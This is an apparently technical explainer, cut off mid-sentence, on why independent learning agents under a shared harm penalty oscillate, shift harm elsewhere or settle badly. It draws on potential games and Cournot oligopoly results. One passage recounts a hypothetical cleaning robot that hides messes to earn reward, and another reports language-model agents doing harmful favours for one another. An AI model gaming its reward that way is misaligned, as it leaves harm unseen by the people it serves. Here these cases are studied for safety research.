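# Oscillation and instability when many AI agents adapt to a shared harm penalty

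## What does it mean for many agents to learn under one shared penalty?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, as does any damage the agents cause. A designer who wants less damage can penalize every agent for the total. The agents then adapt to a penalty that changes as they adapt, so their behavior may not stabilize, and if it does, the outcome may not be good.

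Warehouse robots show how the need for such a charge comes about. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that move shelves between two locations. Each robot has a model of its own task that is good enough to plan the best trip. The model leaves out what happens when several robots carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor at the same time: they block it, and human workers cannot get through. One robot with one shelf bothers nobody. Since the harm lies in the combination, the robots receive a joint penalty, a single number that depends on what all of them are doing. They know nothing about the harm beyond that number. (Rustagi and Saisubramanian go on to split the penalty according to blame; for now, suppose that every robot pays all of it.)

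The blocked corridor is a side effect, meaning harm an agent causes while doing its task that its task reward does not account for. The charge is a shared penalty because every agent receives it and its size depends on the harm they all cause together. The penalty weight, λ, is how much reward an agent loses per unit of measured harm. If λ is zero, the robots ignore the people in the corridor, and if it is high enough, they would stop moving shelves. Each robot is also an independent learner, meaning it updates its behaviour from its own experience and treats the other robots as part of the environment.

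### Four agents and one harm

Suppose four agents each choose a level of activity x_i, which might be the number of large shelves a robot moves in an hour. Activity is worth 12x_i − x_i²/2 to the agent that undertakes it. The first unit is worth nearly 12, each further unit a little less, and beyond 12 units more activity only loses value. Harm depends on the total activity of all four, X, and equals X²/2, so it grows faster than activity does. One agent working alone at 12 would cause harm of 72. Four agents at 12 cause sixteen times as much. (A lone agent here does cause some harm, unlike a lone robot in the corridor, but the extra harm from crowding works in the same way.)

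Without a penalty, each agent raises its activity to 12, where a further increase would bring it no benefit. Total activity across the four agents is then 48, and harm is 48²/2 = 1,152. Each agent gains 72, for a total of 288, which is a quarter of the harm they cause.

Now set λ = 1 and charge every agent the full X²/2. The reward of agent i becomes

12x_i − x_i²/2 − X²/2.

A small increase in activity still brings in 12 − x_i per unit, but it also raises the harm, and with it this agent's charge, by X per unit. The agent does best where gain and cost are equal, at 12 − x_i = X. Write S for the combined activity of the other three, so that X = x_i + S, and the condition turns into

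x_i = 6 − S/2,

or zero where the formula would give a negative number. This is the agent's best response, the action that is best for it while the others keep doing what they do now.

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The four agents are identical, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same level x, with S = 3x. That gives x = 6 − 1.5x, and hence x = 2.4. Total activity is 9.6 and harm is about 46, roughly 4% of its old level. The example has no other equilibrium. An agent at 2.4 has a reward of −20.16, which would fall to −20.52 if it alone moved to 3, or to −20.32 if it alone moved to 2.

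| | No penalty | Equilibrium with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of each agent | 12 | 2.4 |
| Total activity, X | 48 | 9.6 |
| Harm, X²/2 | 1,152 | 46.08 |
| Private benefit of each agent | 72 | 25.92 |
| All private benefits minus harm | −864 | 57.6 |

The rewards are negative because each agent is penalised for the harm of all four. The same harm is therefore counted four times, and an agent that stopped work would still receive a penalty of 25.92 for what the other three do. But an agent's behaviour depends on how the penalty changes when it changes its own activity, and here the penalty works well. The agents' activity levels give a total benefit minus harm of 57.6, the highest possible. This is because the shared penalty makes the example a potential game, in which a single function tracks how each agent's reward changes when that agent alone changes its activity.

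For n agents with a penalty weight λ and a private benefit of 12x_i − (k/2)x_i², where k was 1 above, the same steps give each agent an equilibrium activity of 12/(k + nλ).

### Why the target moves

An equilibrium can exist without the agents ever reaching it. Each agent's best response, 6 − S/2, depends on S, the combined work of three other agents that are also learning. When the others work at 12 each, S is 36 and the agent does best to stop. Once the others have stopped, its best response is 6. The equilibrium level of 2.4 is its best response only when the others average 2.4.

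Researchers can remove this difficulty by letting only one agent learn. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) did this deliberately in *Be Considerate*. They trained an agent to take account of others who would use the same kitchen, but those others followed fixed policies (rules for choosing actions) and acted only after the learner had finished. They reasoned that a robot often cannot make people cooperate and should accept their behavior as given. This setup kept S fixed for the learner.

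Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation will keep earning the same reward on average, but this assumption fails when other agents are changing their policies too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this "moving target problem" with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being the best reply once the opponent learns to counter it, even though the rules of the game stay the same. The problem is worse when agents have less information about one another's policies, and independent learners have none.

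How far the target moves between updates depends on the step size and on whether the agents update simultaneously. The step size, or learning rate, is how far an agent moves in one update. An agent at 12 whose best response is 0 could move all the way to 0 or a quarter of the way, to 9. In a simultaneous update, all the agents change their behaviour in the same round, each reacting to the previous round. If all four agents start at 12 and jump to their best response together, each stops because the other three were active, but the other three have stopped too. With quarter steps they all arrive at 9, where S is 27 and the best response is still 0, so the information each agent acted on is not yet out of date.

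A shared penalty also doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources for a common reward. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up. The common reward rises, so the first agent learns to walk away. The reverse can happen in the four-agent example. If one agent cuts its activity from the equilibrium level of 2.4 to 2 while the others each increase theirs to 3, total activity rises to 11 and the penalty rises from about 46 to 60.5. Had the others stayed at 2.4, the cut would have lowered the penalty to about 42. The agent did less harm but received a larger charge, so if it learns only from its own record, its next update may well go in the wrong direction.

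### Oscillation, displacement and a bad resting point

A shared penalty can disappoint its designer in several ways, and since they call for different remedies it pays to keep them apart.

Harm can oscillate when agents all cut back while the penalty is high and all return when it is low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose AI agents deal with one another, describes a market version. Many shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once, the seller raises its price because of the surge, and the agents all move to the next seller, who does the same. The scenario is hypothetical and has price in place of the penalty, but the mechanism is the same. Oscillation raises average harm even when average activity stays at equilibrium. If total activity in the four-agent example alternated between 4.8 and 14.4, its average would be the equilibrium value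 of 9.6, but average harm would be 57.6 instead of 46. Harm grows with the square of activity, so the high rounds add more harm than the low rounds remove.

Displacement occurs when penalizing one form of harm shifts the harm to another place, time or agent, or into a form that nobody measures. If the penalty covers only one corridor, the robots may take their large shelves through another. Measured harm then falls, but the workers in the other corridor are no better off. The four-agent example cannot show this because it has only one kind of harm and measures all of it. A similar problem can arise with a single agent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for a room without messes and covers the messes with something it cannot see through.

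Harm can also settle at a bad level if the penalty weight λ is too low, even though no agent can do better by changing only its own activity. With λ = 0.25, each agent's equilibrium activity is 6 and harm is 288, more than the 216 that the four agents gain from their work. A weight that is too high discourages useful activity. With λ = 4, harm falls to about 4, but most of the useful activity is lost too, and total benefit minus harm is about 29, compared with 57.6 at λ = 1.

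*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in language-model agents. In its experiment, agents did one another favours that could damage an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the overall rate at which agents did favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the added safety came from less cooperation.

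On a chart of measured harm, oscillation would appear as a wave and a bad resting point as a flat line at the wrong level. Displacement would be indistinguishable from success. These failures can occur together, as when the shopping agents' surge of demand repeats and also moves from seller to seller. But a remedy for one failure may not fix another. Smaller steps may reduce oscillation, for example, but they don't correct a λ that is too low.

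### From one robot to many

Work on side effects in AI safety began with a single agent. Amodei and colleagues asked how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase in its path when it is rewarded only for reaching its goal. A designer can penalise broken vases but cannot list every possible disruption, so they discussed a general penalty for changing the environment. They noted that a robot penalised for every departure from the initial state would also have a reason to resist changes made by other agents. They also observed that people care about side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which are costs that fall on somebody other than the party that causes them, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

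Later definitions kept the focus on one agent. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its model accounts for travel time but not puddles. For harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, they suggest adding a penalty to the agent's existing model. This penalty becomes a shared one when agents cause the harm jointly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that most earlier work either dealt with one agent or treated the others as part of the environment.

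*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "destabilising dynamics" as one of seven risk factors for failures among AI agents. The term covers the feedback loops and unpredictability that arise when systems adapt to one another. The survey sorts the failures by the agents' goals: agents may fail to cooperate although they want the same thing, fail to cooperate because they want different things, or cooperate where they should compete. Hammond and colleagues argue that game theory usually focuses on which equilibria exist and whether they are desirable. For agents that keep learning, they prefer to treat the strategies themselves as quantities that change over time, under rules that include the learning rate.

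The best-known illustration from Hammond and colleagues is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a burst of automated trading. It is imperfect evidence because later studies concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their auction example is closer to the problem of a shared penalty. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues in which automated bidders adapted to one another and failed to converge on bidding their true values, the equilibrium that the rule was meant to produce.

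*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "multi-agent stability" among its principles, and advises those who deploy groups of agents to test them together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. Each warehouse robot would pass such an evaluation on its own. Hammond and colleagues had already suggested that regulators might limit the size and frequency of learning updates, the number of agents that interact, or the timing of updates across systems. In the four-agent example, these limits would apply to the step size, n and the simultaneous update, respectively. They added that research so far had mostly examined small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and the four-agent example is such a game.

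## When does a shared penalty give the agents a common goal?

In a potential game, agents that each pursue their own reward act as if they were all trying to improve the same quantity, the potential. The idea comes from the study of traffic. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal described congestion games, in which each agent picks from a set of resources, such as roads, and the delay on a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose a robot loses one minute when it is alone in a corridor and two minutes when it shares the corridor with another. Rosenthal's potential is the sum of the delays the robots would meet if they were added to their corridors one at a time, so a corridor with two robots counts for 1 + 2 = 3. If one of them moves to an empty corridor, its own delay falls from 2 to 1, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 3 to 1 + 1 = 2. The two changes are equal whatever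 the delays are, because a robot that switches removes the last term from one corridor's sum and adds a new last term to the other's.

Total delay is four minutes when the robots share a corridor and two when they don't, so the move lowers it by 2 rather than 1. The robots' moves do improve a common quantity, but it isn't total delay, which is what a warehouse manager would choose to reduce.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. Write u_i for the reward of agent i, a_i for its action and a_−i for the actions of everyone else. A function Φ of all the actions is an exact potential if, whenever agent i alone changes from a_i to a_i′,

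u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) = Φ(a_i′, a_−i) − Φ(a_i, a_−i).

The same Φ must work for every agent and every such change. Monderer and Shapley also showed that congestion games and finite potential games are the same class in different notation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond, notes that the simplest potential game is a team whose members all receive the same reward, since that reward is itself the potential. Agents under a shared penalty only partly fit this case, because they all receive the same penalty but earn their task rewards separately.

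### From the penalty to the potential

Suppose the task reward of agent i is b_i(x_i), which depends only on its own activity, and every agent pays λH, where H may depend on all the activities. Agent i then receives

u_i = b_i(x_i) − λH(x_1, …, x_n).

The candidate for a potential is the sum of all the task rewards minus a single copy of the penalty:

Φ = b_1(x_1) + … + b_n(x_n) − λH(x_1, …, x_n).

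If agent i alone moves from x_i to x_i′ and harm changes from H to H′, the agent's reward changes by b_i(x_i′) − b_i(x_i) − λ(H′ − H). Φ changes by the same amount, because the other agents' task rewards don't change. Φ is therefore an exact potential. This holds for any shape of H, including harm that grows smoothly, jumps at a threshold or depends on which agent does what.

In the four-agent example, Φ is 57.6 at the equilibrium. If one agent raises its activity from 2.4 to 3, its private benefit rises by 5.58 and the harm rises by 5.94, so its reward and Φ both fall by 0.36. The sum of the four rewards falls by much more, about 18, because the extra harm lowers every agent's reward. Agents under a shared penalty therefore increase Φ, which subtracts the harm only once, rather than maximising their combined reward.

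With λ = 1, Φ is total benefit minus harm, which is why the equilibrium in the example was also the best outcome. With any other weight, the agents still have a common goal, but it differs from the designer's. At λ = 0.25, they reach the maximum value of Φ, 144, but total benefit minus harm is −72.

The task rewards don't have to be completely separate, either. Robots that delay one another in corridors already play a congestion game, which has a potential, and penalizing each of them by λH subtracts λH from that potential. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) proved the same for games in which actions also change the state of the environment.

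### Unequal weights

A designer might charge some agents more than others, so that agent i pays λ_iH. As long as every weight is positive, dividing an agent's reward by its weight changes the units but not what the agent prefers. The rescaled reward is b_i(x_i)/λ_i − H. All agents now pay one unit of reward per unit of harm, and the derivation above applies with

Φ = b_1(x_1)/λ_1 + … + b_n(x_n)/λ_n − H.

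In the original units, agent i's reward changes by λ_i times the change in Φ. Game theorists call Φ a weighted potential. An agent with a weight of zero needs separate treatment. It settles on its favourite activity, and the other agents play a potential game with that choice fixed.

Unequal weights do alter the goal, because Φ counts the work of the most heavily penalized agents for less. Suppose two of the four agents have a weight of 0.8 and the other two a weight of 1.2. Total activity is still 9.6 and harm is still 46.08, but the agents with the lower weight now work at 4.32 each and those with the higher weight at 0.48 each. Total benefit minus harm drops from 57.6 to about 50.2.

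Having separate task rewards matters more when the agents weigh the shared penalty unequally. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik (2008) studied agents that weigh their own delay against everyone's total delay. The game still has an exact potential if all the agents use the same weights, but it may have no resting point if their weights differ. In one example, four agents choose between two identical roads, where the delay per agent is 4 for one user, 8 for two, 9 for three and 11 for four. Three agents care only about their own delay, and the fourth cares only about the total. With two agents on each road, the total is 32. The fourth agent changes roads, because three on one road and one on the other gives 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. One of the selfish agents on the crowded road then switches to the other road to cut its own delay from 9 to 8. This restores the even split,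 so the fourth agent changes roads again and the cycle repeats.

The cycle can occur even if the fourth agent is not a pure altruist. Suppose it minimizes its own delay plus λ times the total delay. Its move then adds one unit to its own delay and reduces the weighted total by λ, so the cycle continues for any λ above 1. The cycle arises because the delays jump from 4 to 8 and then hardly rise. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that when delays grow linearly with the number of users, a weighted potential exists for any mix of weights among the agents.

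### Why agents that take turns must stop

Suppose each agent has finitely many actions, and the agents move one at a time, each changing its action only if the change raises its own reward. Every such move also raises Φ, so the agents can never return to a combination of actions they have left. Because there are only finitely many combinations, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. It holds for any order of moves, for improvements of any size, and for weighted potentials.

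The table shows how the four agents move at λ = 1 when they can only choose whole numbers. They start at 12 and take turns in a fixed order. Each moves to its best response if that is an improvement, and takes the higher number when two are equally good.

| | Activities | Harm | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1,152 | −864 |
| After round 1 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 18 | 36 |
| After round 2 | 3, 2, 0, 4 | 40.5 | 53 |
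| After round 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 50 | 57 |
| After round 4 | no change | 50 | 57 |

Φ rises with every move, even though harm falls far below its final level and then climbs back. Someone who watched only the harm might think that the penalty was failing. The agents don't need to know that Φ is rising, and Alatur and colleagues remark that agents typically don't know the potential. Each agent only compares its own rewards. Taking turns also makes that comparison reliable, because while the other three hold still, any change in an agent's charge comes from its own move.

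### A common goal with a poor result

The agents stop when no single agent's move raises Φ, and Φ may then be well below its maximum. Suppose two robots can each take a short route worth 5 or a long route worth 1. People need one of the routes to be clear, so harm is 10 if the robots occupy both routes and zero if they use the same one. Let λ = 1. Φ is 10 when both robots take the short route and 2 when both take the long route. But if both start on the long route and one switches to the short route by itself, it gains 4 and incurs a penalty of 10, so both stay where they are. Measured harm is zero, but most of the value of the work is lost. With a weaker penalty, where λ is below 0.4, one robot would switch to the short route and the other would follow.

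Removing the private task rewards doesn't remove such traps. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example in which three agents care only about total delay. One road delays each user by 16, 32 or 36, depending on whether it carries one, two or three agents, and the other road always takes 45. When all three agents use the first road, the total delay is 108. Moving two of them to the other road would lower the total to 106, but the first move would raise it to 109. The loss in this example is small, but the finite improvement property doesn't limit how large such a loss can be. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a two-agent game whose potential has one peak at 2 and another at 3. Which peak the agents reach depends on where they start.

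The original four-agent example doesn't have this problem when activity can vary continuously. Each agent's benefit flattens and the harm steepens as activity grows, so Φ has a single peak. If activity is limited to whole numbers, the agents can stop at more than one point. The agents in the table stopped at a Φ of 57, but they would also have stopped at activity levels of 3, 3, 3 and 1, where Φ is 56.

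The property also does not guarantee that the agents will stop quickly. In the congestion games that Hoefer and Skopalik examined, the number of moves before the agents stop can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

The largest gap is that the equation defining a potential covers only a change by one agent while the others stay put, not simultaneous moves. When all four agents are idle, Φ is zero. If one agent moves to 6, its best response, Φ rises to 36, but if all four make that move at once, Φ drops to −72. Congestion games have the same problem, even though they all have a potential. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* that simultaneous learners choosing between two roads can cycle or behave chaotically once there is enough traffic.

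### When the agents want opposite things

The potential existed because the agents' task rewards were separate, or at least had a potential of their own. Suppose two agents each choose between site A and site B. Agent 1 gains 1 if they use the same site and loses 1 if they don't. Agent 2's rewards are the reverse. Sharing a site causes one unit of harm, and each agent receives a penalty of λ for it.

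When they share, agent 1 receives 1 − λ and agent 2 receives −1 − λ. When they are apart, agent 1 receives −1 and agent 2 receives 1. Agent 2 therefore gains 2 + λ by moving away. Agent 1 gains 2 − λ by following, which is worthwhile only when λ is below 2.

| Where they are | Who moves | Gain to the mover |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | Agent 2, to B | 2 + λ |
| Agent 1 at A, agent 2 at B | Agent 1, to B | 2 − λ |
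| Both at B | Agent 2, to A | 2 + λ |
| Agent 1 at B, agent 2 at A | Agent 1, to A | 2 − λ |

After the fourth move, both agents are back at A. They took turns, and each move raised the payoff of the agent that made it, but the cycle repeats as long as λ is below 2. Harm alternates between one and zero. Raising λ from 0 to 1.9 lowers both agents' payoffs without changing this pattern of harm.

The gains also show why the game has no exact potential. They add up to 8 over one circuit, so an exact potential would have to rise by 8 and yet return to its starting value. The weight cancels out of that sum, so no shared penalty, however large, can turn this into an exact potential game. A weight above 2 still stops the cycle, because agent 1's two moves become losses and both agents prefer to be apart. The game then has an ordinal potential, a function that always moves in the same direction as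 the mover's reward but not necessarily by the same amount, and this is enough for the finite improvement property. The agents separate and stay separate, and agent 1 loses 1 in every round from then on.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that every finite game splits in this way into a part that acts like a common interest and a part that consists of conflict, called the harmonic part. In a game with only the harmonic part, agents can keep cycling through the same choices, with each agent improving its own reward whenever it switches. There is also a remainder that affects rewards but not choices, such as the penalty an idle agent receives for the work of others. In the table for the two-site game, each of agent 1's gains is 2 − λ and each of agent 2's is 2 + λ, where the 2 comes from the conflict and the λ from the shared penalty. Candogan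 and colleagues give the example of a road-sharing game with the same clash, in which one driver wants to avoid a second driver who wants to share the road, while a third tries to avoid both.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, by Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), uses the split to score how close a game is to having a potential. The score is the size of the common-interest part divided by the combined size of both parts, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For the two-site game it is λ/(λ + 2), which is 0 with no penalty and one half at λ = 2, where common interest and conflict are equally strong. A high score does not mean the outcome is good. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1, even though both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

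Bichler and colleagues then ran a standard learning algorithm, with all agents updating simultaneously, on games with random payoffs. It rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually converged in games that scored above 0.6. They also split auctions and contests into their two parts and recombined these in different proportions. Each of these games had its own threshold above which the algorithm began to converge. The threshold coincided with the appearance of a strict equilibrium, in which any agent that changed its strategy alone would do worse. The two-site game gains its strict equilibria as λ passes 2. The convergence results are experimental patterns, not theorems, and random payoffs are a poor model of a designed penalty. For instance, average scores in the random games fell as the number of agents grew, whereas agents with separate task rewards and a shared penalty score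 1 regardless of their number.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) shows that agents who take turns end up among combinations of actions where no agent can gain more than the game's distance from the closest potential game, multiplied by the number of possible combinations. The distance is the largest difference between the two games in what an agent could gain from any single move. The guarantee is useful only for small games that are very close to a potential game. The two-site game has a distance of 2 and four combinations, so the bound is 8. This bound excludes no combination while λ is below 2, because no agent could then gain as much as 4.

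When a game is further from being a potential game, a tiny change in rewards can determine whether the agents settle. The same paper gives a two-player example in which lowering one payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below it makes players that previously settled cycle permanently. The two-site game is just as sensitive at λ = 2. Setting the weight to 2.05 ends the cycle, but if the sensors register only 95% of the harm, the effective weight is about 1.95 and the cycle returns.

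A shared penalty thus gives agents a common goal only if their other interests already fit together or the penalty outweighs the conflict between them. Relying on a heavy penalty reduces useful work. If another pair in the same system needed a penalty weight of 2 to stop chasing each other, applying that weight to the four agents of the main example would reduce their total benefit minus harm from 57.6 to about 46.

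## Why do agents that adjust at the same time overshoot?

Four idle agents that all move to 6 at once lower the potential, and the same can happen close to the equilibrium. Suppose all four work at 2.5, slightly above the equilibrium level of 2.4. Each agent's best response is 6 − 7.5/2 = 2.25, but if all four move there, Φ falls from 57.5 to about 57.38. Total activity was only 0.4 too high, so a cut of 0.25 by one agent would have been reasonable, but the four together cut 1.0. This is an overshoot, a joint correction so large that it passes the equilibrium and the agents have to reverse it.

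In some potential games, players who all move at once can still reach an equilibrium. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied games in which the potential takes a random value for each combination of actions and all players switch to their best responses at the same time. They proved that two players with many actions will very probably alternate between two combinations, neither of which is an equilibrium. The players would reach an equilibrium if either one stayed put while the other switched, but both keep switching. With three or more players, simulations usually reached an equilibrium, and more reliably as the number of actions grew. More players therefore helped in those games, but they make equilibrium harder to reach under a shared penalty, because all the agents are correcting the same total.

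### How a common error grows

With n agents, a penalty weight λ and a private benefit of 12x_i − (k/2)x_i², an agent does best where 12 − kx_i = λ(x_i + S). As before, S is the combined activity of the others. The best response is therefore

x_i = (12 − λS)/(k + λ),

or zero where this would be negative. Now suppose every agent is above its equilibrium level by the same small amount e. Each agent finds S too high by (n − 1)e, and its best response is below the equilibrium level by λ(n − 1)e/(k + λ). So the error in the next round equals the present error times

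−(n − 1)λ/(k + λ).

Because the factor is negative, the agents land on the other side of the equilibrium each time they adjust. If its absolute value is less than 1, they land closer each time and eventually settle. With k = λ = 1, the factor is −(n − 1)/2. In the table, each group starts 0.1 above its equilibrium.

| Agents | Factor | Equilibrium activity | Activity of each agent, round by round |
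|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 4.1, 3.95, 4.025, 3.9875 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.1, 2.9 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5, 2.25, 2.625, 2.0625 |

Only an error in the total grows like this. If the four agents work at 4.4, 2.4, 2.4 and 0.4, their total is already correct at 9.6, and their best responses are 3.4, 2.4, 2.4 and 1.4. The total stays at 9.6, and the differences between the agents halve every round. When the total is also wrong, the agents become more alike while the swings in their total widen, so starting them at different levels does not prevent them from moving together for long.

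Over the next five steps, each of the four agents in the table moves to about 2.91, 1.64, 3.54, 0.69 and then 4.96. The formula next gives a negative number, so they all stop. Each agent then finds the others idle and moves to 6. With the others at 6, S is 18 and the best response is 0 again, so the agents keep alternating between 0 and 6. This is a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that the agents approach and do not leave. The swings stop growing only because activity can't fall below zero.

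Harm is 288 in the active rounds and zero in the idle ones, so it averages 144. That is an eighth of the harm without a penalty (1,152), but about three times the harm at equilibrium (46). Total benefit minus harm is −72 in the active rounds and averages −36 overall. The designer would do better to switch the agents off, even though λ = 1 gives the best equilibrium.

These agents would do better with a lower weight. The factor is smaller than 1 in size when (n − 2)λ is less than k. For four agents with k = 1, this means a weight below 0.5. Just below that limit, the agents converge slowly to an activity of about 4 each, where harm is about 128 and total benefit minus harm is about 32. This is less than the 57.6 predicted at equilibrium for λ = 1, but far better than the −36 the agents actually produce at that weight. With two agents, n − 2 is zero and the condition holds at every weight,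 so testing the penalty on a pair of agents would not reveal the problem.

### The same instability among competing firms

Economists found this instability in models of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. In Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Palander in 1939 and Theocharis in 1960 asked what happens if every firm chooses its best response to the others' last output. If price falls linearly with output and each unit costs the same to make, two firms settle at the equilibrium, three oscillate endlessly, and with four or more the equilibrium is unstable. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) quotes Palander's general condition for stability, that n − 1 times the slope of the best response must be less than 1 in absolute value. In the main example that slope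 is −λ/(k + λ), which gives the factor derived above.

The match is exact in the base case. Let the price, after subtracting the cost of a unit, be 12 − X. A firm that produces x_i then earns

x_i(12 − X) = 12x_i − x_i² − x_iS.

An agent under the shared penalty with k = λ = 1 receives

12x_i − x_i²/2 − X²/2 = 12x_i − x_i² − x_iS − S²/2.

The two differ only by S²/2, the harm the other agents would cause by themselves, which agent i cannot change. The firm and the agent therefore have the same best response to every S. A firm that expands lowers the price of everything it sells, and the more the others produce, the less it gains by expanding. The shared penalty discourages activity in the same way.

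Palander and Theocharis looked only at behaviour near the equilibrium. In *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008) followed the firms further, assuming that output cannot be negative. They proved that more than four identical firms always end up alternating between zero and a monopolist's output, unless total output starts at exactly its equilibrium value. When costs differ enough, one or two low-cost firms may instead take over the market and settle at a steady output. In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved that simultaneous best responses in this model can lead only to an equilibrium or a two-round cycle, however the costs differ. In one of their examples, four firms alternate between 10 and 0, as the four agents do between 6 and 0. Firms that move one at a time reach the equilibrium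 because the game has a potential function.

The number of agents matters less if they hardly affect one another. In *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014) model firms that sell different products, so a rival's output lowers a firm's price by only a fraction γ as much as the firm's own output does. The equilibrium is stable for fewer than 1 + 2/γ firms. At γ = 1 this gives the old limit of three, and at γ = 0.5 the limit rises to five, so four firms converge. For robots, γ would be low if they mostly used separate corridors.

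Puu objects that the classic result compares the wrong cases. A firm whose unit cost never rises could serve the whole market alone, so each new firm adds potentially unlimited output. When Puu gave the firms capacity limits that shrink as their number grows, the instability disappeared. The main example shows the same effect if k equals n. Without a penalty, the agents would then do 12 units of work in total, regardless of n. At λ = 1 the factor becomes −(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always smaller than 1 in size. In this model, splitting a fixed job among more agents therefore doesn't cause instability, but adding agents that each bring new capacity can, as when a warehouse buys more robots to move more shelves.

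### The reply from McManus and Quandt

In 1961 McManus and Quandt replied that Theocharis's result depended on how the firms adjust. In their model, as described in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012), each firm changes its output continuously, at a speed proportional to the gap between its best response and its current output. The equilibrium is then stable for any number of firms and any adjustment speeds. Each firm sees the others' corrections while still making its own, so they all slow down as the excess disappears.

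This depends on the adjustment being continuous. Agents that update in rounds act on old information for the length of a round, and the size of their moves matters again. Suppose each agent closes a fraction α of the gap to its best response per round. The common error then changes by a factor of

1 − α(k + nλ)/(k + λ).

In the base case with four agents, this is 1 − 2.5α, so they converge if α is below 0.8. Forty agents converge only if α is below about 0.098. A small enough fraction is safe for any given number of agents, but any fixed fraction becomes unsafe once there are enough of them. Fisher, who replied to Theocharis in the same year, found that small adjustments or rising unit costs can restore stability. He still maintained that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers", and Villanova and colleagues add "whatever that means". For agents that update in rounds,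 it means that the largest safe fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

People seem to make partial corrections without being told to. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, put volunteers in groups of four to play firms for 40 rounds. Players could work out their best response with an on-screen calculator. If everyone had followed it, total output would have ended up alternating between 0 and 198. Instead it averaged about 83, close to the equilibrium of 79.2, and varied less in the second half than in the first. Only about 5% of decisions matched the best response exactly, and more than 20% moved away from it. The players' choices fitted a mixture of best responses and copying the average output of the others. The experiment shows that people don't follow the unstable rule, so it gives little reassurance about software agents that do.

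Agents might also notice the cycle and stop following it. Cánovas and colleagues expect firms to learn a two-round pattern quickly and try to get out of step with the rest. In the four-agent example, one such agent is enough to make the oscillation die out. Suppose it correctly predicts the other three agents' next move and responds to that, while they still react to the previous round. When the others are idle, it works at 6, so in the next round they move to 3 rather than 6, and then to 2.25 and about 2.44. Their error shrinks to a quarter of its size each round. But with eight agents, one agent that predicts correctly can't stop the error from growing.

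Research on firms that use different decision rules also gives mixed results. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) reports that when firms decide in different ways, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions. In *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011), firms could switch between reacting to the last round and using a rational rule that required costly information. Output still fluctuated without end, and it became chaotic as the number of firms increased. Unlike these firms, independent learners have no model of the other agents, so they can't forecast what the others will do.

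### Why smaller steps are not always small enough

Many learning agents never compute a best response. They estimate which direction would raise their reward and move a little way in it. The simplest version is a gradient learner, which changes its activity in proportion to the slope of its reward. (Economists study a similar rule. In *Stability analysis of heterogeneous oligopoly games of increasing players with quadratic costs* (2021), a firm raises or lowers output according to last period's marginal profit.) In the main example the slope is 12 − kx_i − λX. With a step size η, the update is

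new x_i = x_i + η(12 − kx_i − λX),

again with a floor at zero. If all n agents are too high by e, X is too high by ne and the slope is lower by (k + nλ)e. The error after the update is [1 − η(k + nλ)]e. It shrinks if

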